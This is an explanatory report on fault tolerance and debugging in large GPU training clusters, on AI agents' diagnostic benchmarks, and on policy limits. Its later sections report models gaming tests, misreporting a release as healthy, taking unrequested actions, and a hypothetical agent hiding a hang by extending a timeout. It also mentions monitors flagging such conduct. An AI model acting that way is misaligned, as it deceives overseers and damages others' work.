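To avoid restarting the whole run after each failure, Salpekar and colleagues at Meta divided the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group goes offline and the others keep training. The returning group copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins at the next step. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after each failure from ten minutes to three, which would raise effective training time to 80 percent. Training with a group missing changes how much data the model sees in each step, and the evidence that this does no harm comes from experiments on 256 GPUs.

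Google researchers went further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They split a training job into groups of chips, called learners, which train separately and send updates to a central program that doesn't wait for slow or broken learners. They simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips, with each chip failing once a year on average, about six times the Llama 3 rate. At the largest size, a conventional job did useful work 18 percent of the time. Letting the job shrink and continue after a failure raised this to 40 percent, and splitting it into 16 learners raised it to 86 percent. The researchers also trained real models this way on far smaller clusters, with results comparable to ordinary training.

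Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures set no practical limit on the size of training runs. If Llama 3's setup stayed the same as the cluster grew, the time between failures would shrink to the time needed to save a checkpoint at around 70 million GPUs. Storing checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs would raise that figure to about 560 million. But both figures leave out restart time. Meta's full restart took ten minutes, and at Llama 3's failure rate, a job on about 300,000 GPUs would fail that often. At the failure rate Meta saw on its largest cluster, a job on about 180,000 GPUs would fail every ten minutes.

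The evidence therefore suggests that failures limit the size of training runs under particular designs, but not in general. A job that restarts completely after every failure becomes very wasteful somewhere above 100,000 GPUs. Meta was already close to that point and got further by redesigning the software. The redesign was fault-tolerance work, but it was more inventive than tracing a hang or replacing a bad node.

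### Scarce expert time

Most failures no longer need an expert. Over three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs. About 72 percent came with a clear error message or exit code. These typically took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Another 17 percent were restarts by engineers to change the code or data. The remaining 11 percent were hangs, slowdowns and invalid numbers that gave no clear sign of their cause.

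Simple responses can resolve most failures even in very large jobs. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust resolved 64 percent of failures by retrying, returning to an earlier version of the code or removing a machine that had failed a check. Only 1.2 percent needed its most elaborate test, which reruns the job on different groups of machines to find any that compute incorrectly. Meta's automatic diagnosis tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 hangs that engineers caused deliberately, although real faults may be less clear-cut than planted ones.

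The difficult cases can take far longer. One hang at ByteDance took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and finding a GPU that silently corrupted data took over eight hours of testing. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 of 678 interruptions involved invalid numbers or silent corruption. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring values among the model's two trillion had jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers had to work out which server held that part of the model.

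Timeouts in collective operations can take even longer to debug. Liu and colleagues report that it usually takes hours to days, and sometimes weeks. At Meta, a few engineers become experts in these failures, while everyone else spends days relearning the same methods under pressure. These timeouts may also be becoming more common. Watchdog timeouts caused 7 of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions but 61 of the 678 on the later job, though Meta may have classified some failures differently in the two reports.

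A training job can resume long before engineers finish investigating a failure. When a machine may be faulty, ByteRobust can remove the whole group it belongs to, restart the job on spares and leave the diagnosis for later. With groups of eight, this usually removes six or seven healthy machines along with the one or two faulty ones. In one case it removed six machines after a hang, and it took several days of background tests to find that two of them had defective GPUs. ByteDance lost the use of six machines and some staff time during those days, but the training job had resumed.

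This works less well when nobody can narrow down the fault. Once ByteRobust had located a problem, getting the job running again took 93 seconds on average for the most common type of GPU error, but 71 minutes for invalid numbers.

Smaller operators may depend more on experts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers a 504-GPU cluster that had 17 failures in 55 days. That is one per 39,000 GPU-hours, not far from Llama 3's one per 51,000, but recovery was much harder than at Meta or ByteDance. Only four of 12 series of automatic retries succeeded, and manual recovery succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. Typical downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. Five organisations had to work together to diagnose a storage problem that appeared at about 60 nodes but not in tests on two to four. The cluster clearly needed people to keep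 it running, though the comparison between automatic and manual recovery is weak because there were so few cases.

Scarce expertise is the most convincing of the three bottlenecks for runs of up to about 32,000 GPUs, where automation already keeps machine losses from interruptions low. Its size is unknown because the figures from Meta and ByteDance cover the length of individual investigations, but not the total staff time per run or how often projects waited for an expert. An AI agent that could diagnose the difficult cases would mainly free experts for other work. On a cluster like Meta's 32,000-GPU one, a perfect agent could recover at most the 3 to 5 percent of machine time that the job was losing, plus any gain from making the job run faster.

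## How much of the skill is shared with databases, web services and scientific computing?

Much of the expertise that keeps training runs going also exists outside AI labs. Engineers who run databases, websites and scientific supercomputers compare logs from many machines, look for slow hardware and work out why a group of machines has stopped making progress. The overlap is large for hangs, hardware faults and scheduling, and much smaller for problems that involve what the model is learning.

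### Partial failure and timeouts

In a distributed system, some machines can fail while the rest keep running, which engineers call partial failure. It is hard to handle because a missing reply could mean a crashed machine, a slow machine or a broken network link.

Raft, the algorithm that etcd uses, is a standard way for databases to cope with this. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes how it keeps identical logs of commands on several servers. One server is the leader and regularly sends messages to the others. If a server receives no message for a set time, it treats the leader as failed and starts an election. The leader may only be slow, in which case the unnecessary election causes a delay but loses no data. Wrong clocks and long delays can make the system unavailable for a while, but they can't make the logs inconsistent. Cloudflare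 had roughly this kind of outage when repeated elections blocked writes.

Setting a timeout involves the same trade-off in databases and in machine learning training. If the timeout is too short, a database holds needless elections and a healthy training job is killed. If it is too long, the other machines keep waiting for one that will never respond. The timeouts differ only in scale, with Raft systems usually waiting about a second or less and PyTorch's watchdog waiting ten minutes.

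The two fields also share the term "gray failure". AWS's *Gray failures*, guidance for users of Amazon's cloud, defines it as a failure that different observers see differently. The Cloudflare switch, which still looked healthy to its servers, is an example. Deng and colleagues use the term for training jobs that halt without any obvious alert. In both cases a machine's own health check is poor evidence, and the engineer has to see whether work is getting done.

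### Finding where the machines diverged

An engineer with a hung training job reads back through the ranks' logs to find the last point where the logs match. Raft does something very similar automatically. Each log entry has a position and a term number, which goes up with every election. When the leader sends a new entry, it includes the position and term of the entry before it. A server whose log doesn't match rejects the new entry, and the leader steps back one position and tries again.

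Suppose the leader's log in Raft has four entries with terms 1, 1, 3 and 3, and another server's has terms 1, 1, 2 and 2. The leader finds mismatches at positions four and three and a match at position two. The other server then deletes its last two entries and copies the leader's. This works because the leader's log is correct by definition. A training job has no such reference rank, so when ranks disagree, the engineer still has to work out which one went wrong.

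The last error message can be badly misleading in either field. In *PyTorch DDP/NCCL failures on specific GPU nodes*, Maciej, a user of the University of Geneva's computing cluster, reported a small training job with four ranks that hung on one node. The first collective operation timed out after ten minutes, and the final error reported 51 blocks of weights on one rank and none on another, although each rank had built a model of the same size.

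Maciej suspected that the ranks had never received one another's counts, although that message, taken literally, points to a bug in the model. The reasons for the suspicion were that the same code ran correctly on other nodes and that warnings about network connections had appeared before the timeout. Maciej asked the cluster's staff to check how the node looked up host names, which network interface NCCL had picked and whether the drivers were healthy. The report doesn't establish the cause, but a system administrator could carry out all of these checks without knowing what the model was for.

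### Slow hardware and lost packets

Some hardware keeps working but runs far below its normal speed. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports of this from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories. In one, a network card slowed from a billion bits per second to a thousand, which slowed a whole cluster of 100 machines. Tasks that needed data from the affected machine kept occupying slots on healthy machines, so new jobs had nowhere to run.

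They also explain why software can fail to identify the faulty machine. In MapReduce, a method for processing large data sets, "map" machines prepare data and "reduce" machines collect it. Suppose two reduce machines each read from the same two map machines, and one map machine has a bad network card. Both reduce machines slow down equally, so the job manager detects no unusually slow task and doesn't start a replacement. If each reduce machine reported the progress of every transfer separately, the slow transfers would reveal the bad card. ByteDance's Mycroft applies the same idea to training by counting chunks of data.

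Diagnosis is slow in ordinary clusters too. Engineers needed weeks or months to pinpoint 41 percent of the faults in Gunawi and colleagues' collection, and the time was unknown for another 37 percent. Sometimes the cause was far from the symptom, as when one broken fan made the others spin at full speed and their vibration slowed the disks. The collection consists of memorable incidents, so it shows how bad such faults can get but not how common they are. However, Dong, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe slow hardware as a common and severe problem in *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems*.

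Lost network packets cause similar trouble. In one of the reports, losing 1 percent of packets slowed a connection from 1,000 to 150 megabits per second. In another, the network lost 40 percent of large packets and no small ones, so a quick test with small packets would have missed the problem. Large training clusters often use RDMA, which lets a network card read and write another machine's memory directly, so their engineers need different tools and error counters. They still have to trace traffic through cards, cables and switches to find where packets are lost.

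### How a web service avoids a slow machine

The main structural difference is that a web service handles many independent requests, while the ranks of a conventional training job must finish every step together. This matters because rare delays add up when many machines have to respond. If each of N machines is slow with probability p, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one is slow is

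1 − (1 − p)^N

*The Tail at Scale*, an article about large web services at Google, gives the example of a search that needs answers from 100 servers. If each server takes over a second once in 100 requests, 63 percent of searches take over a second. By the same arithmetic, about 81 percent of training steps on 16,384 GPUs would contain a delay even if each GPU were slow only once in 10,000 steps.

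Web services can work around a slow server in several ways. A program can send a request to one server and, if no answer comes quickly, send a copy to another that holds the same data. In a test at Google that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending the copy after 10 milliseconds cut the time within which 99.9 percent of reads finished from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2 percent more requests. A search engine can also return its results without waiting for the last few servers. Operators can put a slow server on probation, sending it only test requests until it recovers.

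Databases can also tolerate some failed or slow servers. A Raft cluster of five servers can lose two and keep working, and a slow minority need not delay the rest. A conventional training job on 16,384 ranks cannot continue if even one is missing, because that rank holds part of the calculation. Newer designs from Meta and Google let groups of GPUs continue without one another, which makes training a little more like a web service.

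This difference changes the order of work more than the skill. The operator of a website can usually remove a slow server and investigate later, while the operator of a training job often has to find the bad machine, or at least narrow down where it is, before the job can run properly again. One slow component can also stall an ordinary service. In one of Gunawi and colleagues' cases, a single very slow disk hung a whole group of servers that were supposed to back one another up.

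### Weather and physics codes also wait for the slowest process

Scientific programs that run on many machines usually communicate through MPI, the Message Passing Interface. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into regions and gives each process one region. At every time step, neighbouring processes exchange the values along their borders. A process can't continue until it receives its neighbours' values, so one stuck process eventually stops the whole forecast, just as one stuck process stops a training job.

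*Stack Trace Analysis for Large Scale Debugging* (Arnold, Ahn and colleagues, 2007) describes a hang in a climate model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The job had 472 processes: 336 simulated the atmosphere, and the others handled the ocean, land, ice and communication between the parts. The hang was intermittent, and engineers reproduced it only twice in ten days of trying.

Engineers collected a stack trace from every process and compared them. Of the 336 atmosphere processes, 335 were waiting for communication. A signal from the operating system had interrupted the other one inside the network library, and the signal handler then tried to take a lock that the process already held. That process deadlocked, and the rest were stuck waiting for it. The engineers found the fault in much the same way as Meta's engineers find a rank that has missed an all-reduce, although it had nothing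 to do with AI or climate science.

Arnold and colleagues built STAT to automate the comparison. It merges the stack traces into a tree and groups processes that are doing the same thing, so a person can examine one member of each group. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stack Trace Analysis Tool* reports that STAT has since handled more than a million processes and supports CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs.

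Comparing processes doesn't always find one that behaves differently. In another hang at the laboratory, which first appeared on 8,192 processes, the groups all looked normal. But the tree pointed engineers to a suspicious loop, where they found that a number had grown too large for its 32 bits, so the loop could never end.

Mismatched communication is also an old problem in this field. *Towards deductive verification of MPI programs against session types* (2013) calls it a major source of errors in MPI programs, often leading to deadlock or wrong results. In a deadlock, processes wait for one another and none can continue. Suppose two processes each send the other a message before receiving one. This works if MPI stores the messages until they are received. If it doesn't, each process waits forever for the other to start receiving.

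A tool called MUST looks for such errors while a program runs. *MPI Runtime Error Detection with MUST* (Hilbrich, Protze and colleagues, 2012) explains that the tool draws a graph with an arrow from each blocked process to every process it is waiting for. A barrier is a collective operation that holds each process until all have arrived, so a process waiting at one gets an arrow to each process that hasn't arrived. If every process must wait for all the processes its arrows point to, a loop of arrows means deadlock. MUST also checks that processes make matching collective calls.

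When Hilbrich and colleagues ran MUST on standard scientific benchmarks, it found a possible deadlock in one based on LAMMPS, a program that simulates molecules. Like the two processes in the example above, LAMMPS could pass every test on one supercomputer and hang on another. MUST's graph is more informative than a watchdog timeout because it shows which process is waiting for which. But MUST made most of the benchmarks take up to about twice as long on 128 processes, which would be a serious drawback in a large training run. It can also miss errors. According to *MPI Errors Detection using GNN Embedding and Vector Embedding over LLVM IR* (2024), no existing tool detects all possible MPI errors.

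Scientific computing clusters and machine learning clusters often use the same job scheduler. NERSC, a US national computing centre, tells users how to diagnose a hung MPI program under Slurm. The user sends an abort signal through Slurm, and a tool collects the stack traces from all the ranks and merges them. A model trained to follow these instructions would practise on scientific software, but most of the steps would also make sense on a machine learning cluster.

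### Serving models without training them

Serving means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A large model may not fit in one GPU's memory, so serving software often splits it across several. Each GPU calculates part of a layer's result, and the GPUs combine the parts with an all-reduce, often through NCCL. If the process on one GPU stops, the others wait, so this kind of hang can happen in serving as well as in training.

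Serving a model requires this tight coordination within each copy, but the copies can run independently, like servers in a web service. Suppose a company has 800 GPUs and runs 100 copies of a model on eight GPUs each. A failed GPU takes out one copy, or 1 percent of capacity, and the company can send requests to the other 99. The same failure would stop a conventional training job on all 800 GPUs. But to repair the broken copy, an engineer checks the same drivers, network links and collective operations as in training, so a task that involves GPUs or NCCL isn't necessarily about training.

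In reinforcement learning, developers often use serving software to generate the model's attempts at each task. Making that software faster or more reliable may therefore also speed up training.

### What remains specific to training

Some problems have no close equivalent in ordinary operations, because an engineer can't recognise them without knowing how a model should learn.

A **loss spike** is a sudden jump in the training loss. A faulty chip, bad data or a poor setting can cause one. An engineer may let the model recover, or return to a checkpoint from before the spike and skip some data. To choose between these, the engineer has to judge how the model is learning, and network traffic logs help little with that.

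**Gradients and optimizer state** exist only while a model is training. Optimizer state is mainly running averages, which a checkpoint must save along with the weights. In one common setup, training needs 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Training a model with 100 billion weights then takes 1.6 terabytes of memory, while serving it might take 200 gigabytes. If a restarted job loads the weights but not the running averages, it may run without errors but learn badly for a while.

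The layout of a model across GPUs is harder to classify. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes different data. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers, and in tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of one layer. Deng and colleagues describe jobs that use all three at once. An engineer has to know the layout to judge whether two ranks should be doing the same thing.

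Scientists need similar knowledge. The user of the climate model already knew that its processes fell into five groups, which made the odd atmosphere process easier to spot. Choosing a layout for training is more specialised, because it depends on how much memory and computation each layer needs. The choice also matters in practice, since uneven division of the layers was a leading cause of slowdowns at ByteDance.

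The faults most distinctive of machine learning appear only as worse learning. Suppose one rank processes a text of 100 tokens and another processes 1,000. If the code averages the error on each rank and then averages the two averages, each token on the first rank counts ten times as much as a token on the second. The ranks stay consistent with one another, the job runs at full speed and no machine reports a fault. An engineer might notice only because the model learns less than a smaller, trusted run suggested it would.

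Silent errors also occur outside AI. Gunawi and colleagues mention processors that sometimes return a wrong result, and a mismatch in an MPI program can corrupt a simulation without stopping it. But a physicist can often check whether a quantity such as total mass or energy has stayed constant. Training has no comparable check, because the loss is supposed to change and nobody knows exactly how fast it should fall.

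No published study measures how much these fields overlap, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases above. "Shared" means an engineer could learn and use the skill without training a model. "Partly shared" means the general method carries over, but some diagnoses also require knowledge of model training.

| Skill | Use outside training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning logs from many machines | Databases, web services, MPI programs | Shared |
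| Reasoning about partial failure and timeouts | Raft elections, cloud services | Shared |
| Finding the first divergence | Repair of Raft logs, hung MPI programs | Shared |
| Tracing network loss | Any large cluster, though the tools vary | Shared |
| Finding slow hardware | Data processing, storage, cloud services | Shared |
| Diagnosing stuck collective operations | MPI programs, model serving | Shared |
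| Scheduling jobs that need many nodes at once | Scientific supercomputers | Shared |
| Saving and restoring a job's state | Databases and simulations, but without optimizer state | Partly shared |
| Working out which ranks should behave alike | Climate models with several components | Partly shared |
| Making multi-GPU programs faster | Model serving, physics codes on GPUs | Partly shared |
| Tracing invalid numbers to their source | Physics simulations | Partly shared |
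| Choosing how to divide a model for training | None | Specific to training |
| Diagnosing loss spikes | None | Specific to training |
| Checking gradients and optimizer state | None | Specific to training |
| Finding faults that appear only as worse learning | None | Specific to training |

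## How well do AI agents already do this work?

AI agents can already find the causes of many cluster faults, and several companies use them for this. They are less reliable at repairing faults on their own. Public tests cover ordinary online services far better than training clusters. Much of the evidence about training clusters therefore comes from companies describing their own successes.

### Tests on online services and distributed software

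Site reliability engineering is the work of keeping online services running, including finding the causes of outages. Benchmarks in this field test whether an agent can find the fault in a broken system, repair it, or both. In live benchmarks, such as *SREGym* (2026), the agent works on running software rather than saved records.

The clearest recent score comes from *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). Earlier benchmarks often used toy programs and simple checks, which the team considered unrealistic, so they built 20 incidents by hand from open-source software that people run in production. Their grader tests whether the repaired system works, whether its overall performance holds steady and whether the agent made the repair safely. An agent that clears an error by breaking something else should therefore fail.

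The best model configuration passed 64.3 percent of the time. Some failed attempts misidentified the fault, others repaired only part of it, and others made the system less safe. There were only 20 tasks, each worth five percentage points, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better. Some models refused tasks on cybersecurity grounds, so their scores may understate their ability.

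In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested only diagnosis, on a larger set of problems. They collected 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems, written in five programming languages, and asked agents to find each bug's cause in the code. They report that current agents fall substantially short of what real debugging requires. Agents repeatedly showed tunnel vision, which they attribute to the lack of an explicit structure for reasoning. Results were also inconsistent because agents varied in how widely they searched with their tools.

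Tunnel vision would be a serious weakness when debugging a training cluster, because an agent that fixates on the first timeout error will usually start by investigating the wrong rank.

Operators also have to deal with several problems at once. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents over a long period in which faults overlap, alerts are noisy, and changes to code or settings cause new problems. Agents often worked out which alerts were related and where the fault was, but as the load increased, they rarely repaired the fault in time. A benchmark that presents one fault at a time, with no deadline, would not reveal this weakness.

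### Tests on GPU clusters

The benchmark closest to this kind of debugging is GF-Bench, introduced in *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters* (2026). It runs PyTorch jobs on several GPUs, injects faults at chosen points and collects the resulting logs and measurements. Because the researchers know which fault they injected, they can check whether a method detects it. They found no earlier framework that produced controlled, labelled failures in distributed GPU jobs.

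GF-Bench also addresses the cost of using language models to read the long logs that many ranks produce. Log parsing shortens these logs by reducing similar messages to a common template, usually dropping the details that vary. In a hung training job, those details may include the rank and the operation's sequence number, which an engineer needs to find where the ranks diverged.

But GF-Bench tests whether a method detects a failure, not whether an agent can find the faulty line of code, repair it and get the job running again. A high score would show only that the agent could do the first part of an engineer's job.

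### OpenAI's tests on its own research problems

OpenAI has tested its models on problems that delayed its own staff and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The hardest of these tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, used 20 research and engineering problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs.

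OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 includes a test in which models received the code and the records of the affected runs and had to explain what had gone wrong. Typical problems were unexpected slowdowns, strange training measurements and subtle bugs. Models were scored on their first attempt at each problem. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score, 5.8 percent, or just over one problem in 20, and GPT-5.5 scored no higher.

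OpenAI then dropped the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, explains that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. The impossible problems probably don't fully explain the low score. Even if half the problems had been impossible, a score of 5.8 percent overall would mean solving only 11.6 percent of the rest. But the test doesn't measure the models that OpenAI released from July onwards, which did much better on an easier debugging test.

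The easier test contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which experienced researchers took hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 percent in April. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 78.05 percent for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs.

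| Test | Problems | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day | 5.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Internal Research Debugging | 41 bugs that took researchers hours to days | 78.05% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't transfer directly to cluster debugging. OpenAI notes that many of the bugs require searching through large amounts of information but no novel infrastructure. An agent could therefore do well by reading code and experiment records, without dealing with a failing network or an unresponsive GPU. GPT-5.5 was also less reliable on bugs that would have taken a researcher longer, even though that analysis counted any help that would unblock the researcher as a success.

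OpenAI's other tests of self-improvement cover performance work more closely than failures. In one, called NanoGPT, an agent gets one GPU and tries to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the starting time that the agent saves:

score = (t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

The test scores an agent by the fraction of a program's running time it eliminates, so cutting ten minutes to four scores 0.6. The best human solution scores 0.7238, which means it takes a little over a quarter of the original time. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test job runs on one GPU, so it has no other ranks to wait for and cannot suffer the collective failures that make large clusters hard to debug. OpenAI cautions that the test does not demonstrate an ability to operate training runs at the largest scale.

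OpenAI's SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 percent of the benchmark's challenges within four attempts. This is not evidence about cluster operations, because the "SRE" in the name does not have its usual meaning of site reliability engineering.

OpenAI's April card defined a "High" level of self-improvement ability as equivalent to that of a capable mid-career research engineer. GPT-6 Astra remained below OpenAI's indicative threshold for that level on the debugging test. OpenAI's overall assessment changed in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating is only indirect evidence of skill at cluster debugging, because a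 research engineer's work includes much more than repairing clusters.

### What companies report from their own clusters

At Meta, an agent now handles much of the routine for diagnosing watchdog timeouts. Liu and colleagues write that, unlike the tool that lists mismatches between ranks, the agent can read unfamiliar code and explain which condition made one rank skip an operation. It also suggests two or three precise checks that would confirm the diagnosis.

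The agent works with "a little directional support", and a person validates the cause and makes the repair. Liu and colleagues' account is good evidence that Meta's engineers find the agent useful, but they don't report its success rate, how many timeouts it has handled or how much time it saves.

They would also like an agent to watch a job while it runs and flag code that could send ranks down different paths before it causes a hang. Changing the design of training software could also prevent these hangs. In PyTorch Monarch, a central controller directs the job, so the ranks no longer have to reach the same decision separately. If designs like this spread, failures in collective operations would become less common, and an agent's skill at diagnosing them would matter less.

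AMD, which makes GPUs, has published more detail. *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes three sets of written instructions that AMD ships with its open-source training software. One tells an agent how to read a job's log and classify the failure. Another covers the performance of the computation, and the third covers a database of measurements from the GPUs, network, processors and training program. The instructions specify which queries to run, how to interpret the answers and what to try next. The agents that follow them are Claude Code and Cursor, which are general-purpose coding tools.

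Huang and Gu report five cases, all successful.

| Job | What the user saw | What the agent concluded | Evidence for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GPUs | Nothing wrong; asked for a performance analysis | A breakdown of where the time went | No fault to confirm |
| 192 GPUs | Throughput down 23% | Four nodes had network trouble | Throughput rose 30% without those nodes |
| 192 GPUs | A crash blamed on two dead processes | Both processes were still working | Their power use and network traffic matched those of a healthy neighbour |
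| 192 GPUs | A job restored from a checkpoint ran 1% slower than a new one | The restore had left extra threads running | Two software patches cut the gap to 0.15% |
| 192 GPUs | Throughput declined from about step 450 | The model had changed how it divided work internally | A training measurement jumped at the same step |

The job that ran 1 percent slower required the most investigation. The agent compared it with the faster job and found that both had the same settings, GPU use, power consumption and network health. But each machine in the slower job had about 35 threads ready to run on its CPUs, compared with 18 in the faster job. The agent then searched both logs and found that the slower job had opened extra communication channels between GPUs while loading its checkpoint. It traced them to a function in the checkpoint library that never closed the channels, so their background threads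 kept competing for CPU time throughout training.

The agent found this fault by comparing two systems, ruling out common causes and following the remaining difference into unfamiliar code. Debugging a database or a web service takes the same skills. The last case in the table was more specific to machine learning. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. A penalty for using the sub-networks unevenly had jumped, which shifted the model's data onto different and slower routes. An agent that knew only about computer networks and processors could have ruled out a hardware fault, but it would have had trouble explaining the slowdown.

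The evidence for the mixture-of-experts diagnosis is also weaker. The agent found only that two changes happened at the same time, and Huang and Gu describe no experiment that reversed the slowdown. In the other job, removing the four bad nodes restored normal speed, which is close to proof that they were the cause.

AMD reports that each short prompt produced a useful result within minutes, but several of the cases were hard to attribute at first and needed repeated analysis and correction. It also warns that diagnosis can stall if important measurements are missing, and that several simultaneous faults can mislead the agent. It wants a person to confirm any recommendation with serious consequences. AMD chose these cases to show its software at work, so they demonstrate what an agent can do with good instructions and data rather than how it usually performs.

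Agents also help on larger clusters. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. Its developers are trying out agents that write diagnostic reports from the system's alerts, the job's layout and records of earlier faults. In early use, the agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes, though engineers still have to confirm the root cause. The developers have already extended ARGUS from initial training to reinforcement learning and plan to use it for serving models.

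OpenAI and Anthropic have made broader claims. In February 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug its own training. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's team was "blown away" by how much the model had sped up its own development, but the team's enthusiasm is not a measurement of the speedup. The same model scored 5.8 percent on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, so it evidently could help with everyday faults but failed on almost all of the problems that had held up a whole team.

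In a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, co-founder Tom Brown said that moving to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months of work. According to the transcript published by Willison (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos got Claude running on AMD GPUs in three days with almost no human help, and Claude adapted or wrote nearly all of the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU.

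Writing kernels is performance engineering and requires some of the same knowledge as diagnosing a slow GPU. But Brown did not describe a failure in a large training job, and he was speaking to potential buyers of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's account of Claude tracing thousands of crashing jobs to one debugging setting is closer to cluster debugging, though it too describes a single success.

### Failures that matter in a live cluster

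An agent that only reads logs can waste an engineer's time with a wrong answer, but one that can also restart jobs, edit code and delete files can destroy weeks of work. AMD's recommended setup therefore lets the agent read logs and measurements but gives it no way to submit, change or cancel jobs.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes a case in which a model reported that a production release was healthy without checking it sufficiently. Such a report can do more harm than admitting failure, because the engineer may stop looking for problems.

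In a related test, OpenAI placed other people's changes and data where an agent might overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for leaving them alone, but 0.44 for both leaving them alone and completing the task correctly. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88 and 0.44. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, although this remained rare.

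Some agents try to pass a test without doing the work. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12 percent of its runs on a set of cybersecurity tests. On one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected so much cheating by the same model that it did not trust its estimate of how long a task the model could complete. An agent debugging a cluster might similarly hide a hang by lengthening the watchdog's time limit.

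Newer models seem to behave better. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that a model that shows no failures in its tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

### Would an exclusion rule prevent the ability or slow its growth?

An exclusion rule adopted now would be too late to prevent AI agents from gaining the ability to diagnose cluster faults. It would restrict future training, so the models that already diagnose faults at Meta and AMD would keep their skills. It also would not cover AMD's written instructions, because they change what an agent does without changing the model's weights. When a diagnosis at AMD fails, engineers revise the instructions so that the agent can handle a similar fault next time. A company could keep improving its agents this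 way while obeying the rule.

The rule could still slow further progress. The best scores on Incident-Arena and OpenAI-Proof Q&A both fall within the range of pass rates, roughly 2 to 70 percent, that Barber and Denain's interviewees considered useful for training. These scores are averages, and a model may always or never solve some of the tasks, but they suggest that developers could still train better agents on problems of this difficulty.

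The best published score on OpenAI's debugging test rose from 50.5 to 78.05 percent in about five months. OpenAI does not say how much of this gain came from training on similar bugs and how much from general improvement in its models. If most of the gain came from general improvement, banning training on cluster tasks would slow a developer's progress only slightly.

Agents have the most room to improve at repairing faults under pressure, handling several faults at once, and checking that a repair has worked. A developer could train agents in all three skills on simulated databases and web services, which the exclusion rule would allow.

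## What limits have companies and lawmakers set so far?

Anthropic restricts what customers can get its Claude models to do, bills in the US Congress would ban AI systems with certain capabilities, and a draft treaty would restrict research. Most limits from companies and lawmakers are not aimed at training tasks, and these three would treat a cluster-debugging task quite differently.

| Limit | Status | What it restricts |
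|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 safeguard | In force since June 2026 | Customers' requests |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not law | Capabilities, with a pause on advanced AI development |
| Representative Casar's narrower ban | Named as a priority in November 2026 | Self-improvement, without a separate definition |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned as of late September 2026 | Self-improvement, with licences for training and deployment |
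| Draft treaty | A proposal by researchers | Research |

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its system card announced a new restriction on requests for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples given were building the software for a model's first and largest stage of training, distributed training infrastructure, and the design of machine learning chips. Repairing a hung job on thousands of GPUs closely fits the example of distributed training infrastructure.

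At first, users would not have known when the restriction applied, according to the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic could make Claude's answers less useful by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small piece of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

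Weakening a model's help without telling users would be especially harmful in debugging. An engineer who receives a plausible but wrong diagnosis of a hang may spend hours testing healthy machines, and has no reason to try another tool.

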